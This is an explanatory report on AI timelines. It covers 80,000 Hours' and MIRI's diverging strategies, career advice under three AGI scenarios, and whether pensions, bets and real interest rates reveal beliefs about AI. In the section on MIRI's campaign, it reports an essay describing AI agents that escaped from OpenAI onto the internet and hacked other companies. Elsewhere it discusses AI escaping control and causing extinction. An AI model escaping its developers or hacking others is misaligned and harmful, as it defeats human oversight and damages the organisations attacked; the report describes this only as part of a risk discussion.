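80,000 Hours could also lose readers' trust if AGI comes late. Someone who gives up a medical career for AI policy in 2026 and finds in 2035 that AGI is still far off has lost much more than someone who only read *AI 2027*. The organisation has since become more careful with dates. Its May 2026 strategy gives the date for AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as "likely by 2040", and potentially much sooner. In a footnote, the organisation explains that staff chose a conservative date so that the page wouldn't become outdated, and asks readers not to treat it as its current view. This protects its reputation, but a reader deciding between a two-year plan and a ten-year one needs the current view.

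80,000 Hours has also not said what would make it reverse its change in strategy. In 2025 it promised to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. In its 2026 strategy, it says only that its work would change if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem. A usable condition would specify a measurement and a period, such as two years without growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. The omission has not mattered yet because AI progress has sped up instead.

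80,000 Hours grew from about 37 staff in 2024 to 50 in May 2026, when it was hiring for eight more positions. It focuses on AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological risks that AI makes worse. Its first long video, about *AI 2027*, had 5.1 million views by September 2025.

### Todd's three scenarios

Todd turned the general career guide into a book, also called *80,000 Hours*, in 2026. Most of it is advice that people can use whatever cause they favour. In a May interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd used three scenarios to explain how AI timelines affect that advice.

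| Scenario | When AGI arrives | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The AI companies are right, and AI soon automates its own research | 2028–2030 | Helping now with the skills one has |
| The companies are too optimistic, because computing power and other bottlenecks slow them down | Early 2030s or somewhat later | A few years of building skills and seniority first |
| Current methods run out and more computing power costs too much | After a plateau of perhaps several decades | Trying many options and building skills for longer |

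Todd took the first scenario more seriously after a visit to San Francisco in February. Several people with good forecasting records told him there was a 10% chance that AI research would be automated within the year.

Some people, like Greenblatt, would act as if the first scenario is true. Todd objects that a student who has just started college might not have graduated by 2029, and that a person who has spent ten years rising through government may be able to do 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Each year of waiting therefore adds to what someone can do, but it also reduces their leverage as more people join the field. Todd says the best year to aim for is where the curves for ability and leverage cross, though strictly it is the year when their product, weighted by the chance that AI arrives then, is greatest. He tells established people to concentrate on the shortest scenario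 and young people to plan for somewhat later dates.

Levin's figures, from the section on which date to plan for, give a rough test of this. With his weights for leverage, about 13% of the importance of all future work falls after 2036. Someone who contributed nothing until then would have to be about eight times as effective afterwards to match a person who worked at a constant level from today. Todd's lower estimate for the senior official, ten times, is slightly above that threshold, and his higher one is well above it. Real careers are less extreme, since officials do useful work on the way up and the person who starts today also improves.

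METR's November report makes the first scenario more likely than it seemed in May. That strengthens the case for an experienced lawyer or engineer to move immediately. It changes less for a first-year student, who can't become a senior official by 2028 whichever forecast is right.

Todd says people who want to move quickly can often do so in months. He advises them to take a short course on the field, talk to people at the organisations they might join, and ask them how to become the best possible candidate in three months. He then suggests applying widely, including for fellowships, and doing a small project to show what they can do. Those who get no offers could spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere. The field needs managers, lawyers and writers as well as researchers, and people who keep their present jobs can donate.

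In about 2016, Todd thought that building up effective altruism would do more good than working on AI, partly because a community can switch causes if its priorities change. As his timelines shortened, he moved to working on AI. He almost wishes he had moved earlier, because many people who did are now senior in research teams, charities and governments. Their seniority took ten years to build, which also supports the advice to be patient.

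### Why MIRI turned away from research

MIRI has changed course more often than most research groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment. It tried mathematical theory from 2013 and a more engineering-heavy approach from 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its head, wrote that the 2017 approach had "largely failed". In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

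In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, making it seem more likely that AGI needed few further breakthroughs. The public also took the danger from AI more seriously than MIRI had thought possible. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week. That November, the Senate majority leader opened a forum by asking the guests, including MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, for their probability of doom. In his submitted statement, Bourgon (2023) still introduced MIRI as a group that studies the technical challenges of making advanced AI safe.

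In January 2024, Bourgon published MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which put policy and communication ahead of research. He wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed quickly enough and that governments now seemed more likely to act. He thought the new plan was also "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of looked worse.

MIRI's argument for a global ban depends only loosely on when AGI arrives. MIRI's *The Problem* claims that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI's leaders decline to name a year in public, although Soares does not save for retirement. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52. Attendees at the 2026 Summit gave almost the same median,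 but hardly any of them run campaigns for a global ban.

They can leave the year open because they think a solution is so far off. If alignment needs fifty years of work, it will come too late whether AGI takes nine years or fifteen. Yudkowsky and Soares go further, arguing that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would first use technology to make some people much more intelligent, then leave the problem to those people. People who make a conditional claim also avoid the embarrassment of a missed date, which the *AI 2027* team may face, but outsiders have fewer ways to check the claim before it is too late.

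Some of MIRI's staff disagreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart thought research remained MIRI's strength and doubted that regulation would get far within three years. She wanted MIRI to produce evidence that could persuade government scientists and AI companies, and to work on safety standards. A reader of the update objected that only perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. The reader pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. Progress that depends on a new idea can look hopeless until someone has it. This is a reasonable argument against being certain that alignment research will fail, but it gives no grounds for expecting the idea by 2032.

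### The campaign for a halt

MIRI (2024) said its communications strategy aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Until they agreed, it wanted them to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the laws and controls on computing power that would let them stop later. It would not organise protests or build frightening demonstrations. It also rejected advice to be more diplomatic, because other groups were already doing that and MIRI thought audiences were numb to that approach. MIRI still wants people to build superintelligence one day, once they know how to do so safely. By December 2024, it was calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research.

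Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became an immediate bestseller. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening," Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025) in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. Two months later, MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would halt dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Another MIRI paper compared four ways of governing AI and found that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

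A halt would work only as well as it was enforced. One reader of the *TIME* essay interpreted it as asking governments to commit in advance to military strikes on countries that build powerful AI, including nuclear powers. Such a policy could start a nuclear war. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is nearly certain may accept that risk, but the policy looks much worse to someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%.

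It is hard to tell how well the campaign is working. At the end of 2025 MIRI (2025) reported more productive talks with policymakers, and several members of Congress had said that the book influenced them. But in March 2026 a host introduced an interview with Soares by saying "we just stopped talking about the end of the world" (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*). In April Senator Bernie Sanders, who supports a treaty, said the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat.

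The summer was more favourable. In June, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, as MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) noted. An essay by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) on the book's first anniversary described AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI onto the internet and hacked other companies. By the autumn, according to MIRI, some heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. Events like these probably changed more minds than any book, but MIRI had a treaty ready when they happened.

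Its tone has shifted slightly too. In 2026 it started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots. It hopes that people who come for those subjects will stay for the long-term risks. That fits the message tests described earlier, in which everyday subjects did better than extinction.

### The belief that separates them

Both organisations expected AGI around the early 2030s or thought it might well come by then, so their timelines don't explain why one sends people into AI safety and the other wants to stop AI. The difference comes from how likely each thinks AI safety work is to succeed. Suppose one plan would recruit enough people to double the odds that humanity survives superintelligence. Suppose another is a campaign with a 5% chance of bringing about a long halt, after which the chance of survival would be 80%. The recruiting plan is better unless survival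 was very unlikely to begin with.

| Chance of survival with neither plan | Gain from recruiting | Gain from campaigning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 point | 4 points |
| 50% | 17 points | 1.5 points |

Someone who starts at 1% should campaign, because their odds would still be very poor even if recruiting doubled them. Someone who starts at 50% should recruit, although both expect AI in the same year. On these numbers, the two plans are equally good at about 4%.

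A MIRI staff member said much the same when answering comments on the 2024 update: they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, calls the problem tractable now. It also worries about dangers that solving alignment would not remove, such as a small group using obedient AI to seize power. People can work on those dangers without any breakthrough in alignment.

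The two plans partly overlap, since some of the people 80,000 Hours sends into policy and communications could work towards a halt. Todd wants political support for a pause if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, and thinks even a year or two would be very helpful. A pause of that length would be enough for researchers who are close to an answer. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI asks for a halt lasting "a very long time", because its leaders think researchers are nowhere near an answer.

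## Pensions, savings and interest rates as tests of belief

Some people who expect advanced AI within a decade have stopped saving for old age, while others with similar beliefs save much as before. Saving can make sense even for someone who sees a large chance of catastrophe, so an ordinary pension is poor evidence that its owner doesn't believe in short timelines, though critics often treat it as such. Economists have also looked for these beliefs in interest rates, which in standard theory should rise if investors expect AI to bring either extinction or enormous wealth.

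### What people say they do

Nate Soares of MIRI puts nothing into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around, as Wong (2025) reported in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw on a pension, if people are still here. Elon Musk, citing only the optimistic case, predicts that within a decade or two AI will create such abundance that nobody will need to save for retirement. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, replied that AI cannot suspend the basic laws of economics.

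An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a 2022 party in London where an alignment researcher said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, despite government incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. The writer then wondered whether to save less too. Several readers replied that they were still paying into their pensions, and one joked that people working to prevent catastrophe could think of the money as a performance bonus. An Australian reader, impressed by two new AI models, regretted all the money they had already locked away.

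In a 2023 thread on the same forum, one person said their forecast had shortened by about 20 years in a few months, which felt like a terminal diagnosis. They sought counselling, took antidepressants, moved towards a career in AI and began donating only to reduce existential risk. They also spent more freely and threw more parties, but they kept saving for retirement. Another participant was torn about having children.

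These anecdotes probably overstate how much people change their behavior, because someone who has emptied a pension has a better story to tell than someone who has done nothing. The surveys described earlier covered when people expect AGI and how dangerous they think it is, not what they do with their wages, so they can't show how common any of these choices is. Family choices are especially hard to interpret. People can save a little less if they become a little more worried, but having a child is a yes-or-no decision, so a large change in belief may leave most people's decisions the same.

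### A saver who may never need the money

The typical attendee at the 2026 Summit had a median date of 2033 for AGI, but put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment this century at 25%. They could easily think they will probably have an ordinary old age. A 35-year-old, for example, might see a 30% chance of never needing a pension because AI will have either killed everyone or made everyone rich by 2056.

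If investments earn 4% a year above inflation, $1,000 grows to about $3,240 in 30 years. Given the 70% chance that the saver will need the money, its expected value is about $2,270, which is what a safe return of 2.8% a year would produce. The risk reduces the return by as much as a 1.2% annual fund fee. If an employer adds 50 cents to each dollar, the expected value rises to about $3,400, more than the saver would have had with no risk and no employer contribution.

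How much to save depends on how quickly the benefit of extra spending shrinks as spending rises. If each doubling of spending adds the same amount to someone's wellbeing, their ratio of saving to spending should fall in proportion to their chance of needing the money. With a 70% chance, someone who would otherwise save 15% of their pay and spend 85% should multiply that ratio by 0.7 and save about 11%.

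| Chance of never needing the money | Equivalent safe return | Share of pay to save |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 15% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 8% |
| 90% | −3.7% | 2% |

A colleague who saw someone saving 11% of their pay could not tell that they expected AGI in 2033. Only people who are nearly sure of doom should save almost nothing. The psychologist Paul Bloom met one of them, a computer scientist who had told a festival audience that there was a 99% chance of AI wiping out humanity within about ten years. Bloom asked whether he saved for retirement or for his children's education, and he avoided the question. Bloom's suspicion is reasonable, since a 99% chance implies saving about 0.2% of one's pay. It would be much less reasonable if the scientist had said 30%.

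Tax rules make the test weaker still. Americans can withdraw their contributions from a Roth individual retirement account at any time, and they pay no tax on the investment gains if they leave the money in until they retire. One participant in the 2023 thread pointed out that even someone certain the world will end by 2030 should therefore prefer a Roth account to an ordinary taxable one. Retirement accounts also have some protection from creditors and often don't count in means tests.

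Short timelines can even be a reason to save more. If AI takes over most work, wages may fall, and people may have to live on what they own. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models each household's share of the new AI labour as depending on its wealth when the technology arrives. A worker who expects AI in 2033 and fears unemployment more than extinction would want to build up savings as quickly as possible. The size of a person's pension is therefore weak evidence of their timeline.

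Savings are also weak evidence of longtermism, because a pension mainly benefits its owner. Donations and career changes are a better test of what people believe about AI risk, and many of those most worried about it have given up other work to try to prevent it.

### Why it is hard to bet on the end of the world

The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have often challenged people who predict doom to back their views with money. Someone who bets on extinction and wins can't collect, so the other side has to pay first. Caplan did this in 2017, when he paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here in 2030.

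This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who thinks extinction is 50% likely expects to repay only $100 on average, so the terms are good for a believer. They are also tolerable for a sceptic who trusts the believer to pay. But the need for trust limits the size of the bet, and $100 is too little to show how strongly either man holds his view.

Betting against shares doesn't solve the problem. AI could bring several years of extraordinary profits before it escapes control, and anyone who had bet on a crash would lose their money during those years, before AI killed them. The bet would pay off only if investors became frightened early enough for the winnings to be spent.

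Borrowing is more promising in theory. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, whose January 2023 argument about AI and interest rates was widely discussed, imagine someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction next year. If this person borrows $10 at no interest, they expect to repay only $5. Borrowing remains attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%, when the expected repayment equals the $10 borrowed. A donor who thinks this way could borrow to fund AI safety now, the reverse of patient philanthropy. In practice, individuals pay much more interest than governments do, and most lenders want repayments to start within months.

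One objection is that this is bad strategy. A card player in a losing position assumes that the cards they need will come, because nothing they do matters otherwise. Likewise, someone who sees a 95% chance of doom might plan entirely for the other 5%, when they will want their savings. This is a reason to keep some money, but not as much as a person who expects to live would keep. If present pleasures count at all, a smaller chance of having a future should shift some spending towards the present.

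People don't always respond to a shorter life in this way. According to an essayist who looked at research on terminal illness, a fatal diagnosis changes people's non-medical spending surprisingly little. Chow and his co-authors cite cases in which life expectancy did affect people's decisions. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. They resemble a young person with a short AI timeline more than terminal patients do, because they learn about the danger while they are healthy and still have long-term choices to make.

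### Why interest rates should rise

If enough investors expected to die or become very rich soon, they would save less and borrow more. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savings. Chow and colleagues argued that this makes the real interest rate, meaning the return above inflation, a measure of the market's AI timeline. The underlying formula is standard in economics:

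r = ρ + δ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how much people dislike having much more to spend in some years than in others. (The three economists include δ in ρ.)

With impatience at 1%, growth at 2%, σ at 1 and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. Extinction risk has a smaller effect unless it is concentrated in a few years. Ord's one-in-six chance over a century adds only about 0.2 percentage points, whereas a 25% chance within the next ten years would add 2.9 points.

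Because 30% growth is uncertain, the economists also built a model in which transformative AI may arrive in any year. They based the arrival probabilities on Cotra's 2022 forecast and assumed a 15% chance that AI would be misaligned and cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30%. The model gives a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% when there is no prospect of transformative AI.

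A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Money repaid after AI arrives is worth almost nothing to the lender, who will be either dead or very rich. A 30-year loan is therefore valuable mainly if AI has not arrived by the end, and on these probabilities the chance of that is about 37%. To make up for the other 63%, the lender needs extra interest of −ln(0.37)/30, or 3.3 percentage points a year. The full model gives 3.1 because AI that arrives shortly before repayment has had little time to make anyone rich. Whether AI is aligned has little effect on the interest rate, because repayment is worth little to a lender who is either dead or very rich. Moving from certain alignment to certain extinction raises the model's rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

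| Forecast for transformative AI, as of early 2023 | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

The 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and his colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years, and that people with short timelines should either reconsider them or bet that interest rates would rise.

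### The evidence behind the formula

The argument holds only if real interest rates rise with expected growth. Earlier studies often found a weak or negative link, but most estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which is a poor guide when prices are changing quickly. The three economists instead used the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, which measure the real rate more directly. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

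That comparison covers only a few decades in four countries whose economies tend to move together. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), adds professional forecasts from 89 countries and changes in expected growth caused by new patents. It also finds that higher expected growth raises real rates. None of this evidence comes from an economy growing at a rate near 30%. There is also no good evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates, so the economists turned to Malawi and Huntington's disease.

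### Reasons the test might fail

Growth might not reduce people's desire to save if AI creates things worth waiting for. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that televisions have become better as well as cheaper. If a dollar buys far better things in 2040 than it does today, such as a cure for ageing, people may want to save more and rates could fall. Chow and colleagues accept this exception and two others. Growth would have no effect on rates if people cared only about how much they have compared with others, and greater uncertainty about growth could lower rates because anxious people save more. These exceptions all concern AI that goes well. Extinction risk still raises interest rates in every model they consider.

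But traders may have little reason to price in that risk. If AI takes over in a single night, anyone who bet on rising rates will never be paid, which is the same reason Caplan had to pay Yudkowsky in advance. The economists reply that this problem arises only if the takeover is very sudden and investors fail to see it coming. They add that borrowing makes sense either way, since a borrower has the money before the disaster. That is correct, but borrowing would move interest rates only if many people did it on a huge scale. Private investors held about $17 trillion of American government debt in 2023, so mortgages taken out by a few thousand worried AI researchers would have no visible effect.

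Inequality makes the prediction even less certain. In Maresca's 2025 model, where wealth brings a share of AI labour, interest rates rise sharply before AI arrives. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca finds that AGI could push the safe interest rate close to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Much of the gain could go to shareholders, while the households that buy safe bonds worry about losing their wages. Two reasonable models by the same economist therefore give opposite results, so a low interest rate can't by itself rule out short timelines.

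### What happens when a new model comes out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tested the theory by measuring how US bond yields moved around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. If new models make investors expect transformative AI sooner, long-term yields should rise. Instead, they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier.

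On the standard formula, this would mean that each release lowered either expected growth or the chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Good news about AI seems unlikely to do either. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig offer a more natural explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth raises the government's tax revenue a lot but its spending only slightly, so its debt becomes safer and investors accept a lower return. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of that debt. Investors could therefore be expecting more growth from AI even as yields fall.

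The pattern may also depend on which releases one counts. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 releases, including 23 of open models, which anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases, rose by about as much around open ones, and hardly changed when he combined the two. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the AGI forecast earlier and those that moved it later. He also calculated that the estimates in the 2025 version of their paper imply that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, which seems too large a fall to come from AI news alone. With so few releases and so much other news, these studies are better evidence that investors pay attention to AI than of what they expect from it.

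### Real rates in 2026

Real interest rates have risen since the argument first appeared. By August 2026 the American 30-year real rate was around 3%, close to its highest in 18 years (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The ten-year real rate reached 2.92% on 16 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in the ordinary ten-year yield between February and September came from the real rate, not from higher inflation expectations.

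If the prospect of transformative AI caused the whole rise of 1.4 points in the 30-year rate, the shortcut above would imply that investors had added about a one in three chance of it arriving within 30 years. The invented forecast from the opening section, with its median of 2032, would call for a rise of nearly six points. Even the LEAP experts' later dates would call for about two. (Both figures are too high if AGI leads to neither extinction nor 30% growth.)

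Much of the rise has other causes, however. Analysts whom Robertson interviewed pointed to large government deficits, solid economic growth, central banks that no longer buy bonds, and borrowing by technology companies. Firms such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. That borrowing reflects a belief that AI data centres will be profitable, but they could be profitable without AI causing extinction or explosive growth. Kirchner, in *What's not to like about rising bond yields?*, guesses that Halperin would say rates haven't risen as much as they would if investors expected AI to transform growth, and suggests that investors may have reasonable doubts about how fast AI will spread.

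People who accept the *AI 2027* team's latest dates therefore have to believe either that bond investors are badly mistaken or that the formula doesn't apply to AI. Both are possible, since professional forecasters have underestimated AI for years and the formula has some serious exceptions. A believer who thinks investors are mistaken can bet against long-term bonds, and at least one has. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, has written that he bet against 30-year government bonds. A fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds typically loses about 20% of its value for each percentage point that real rates rise, so someone who bet against one at the end of 2022 would have gained roughly 28% by August 2026, before costs. They would still not know whether rates rose because investors had come to share their view of AI or because governments and technology companies had borrowed a great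 deal of money.
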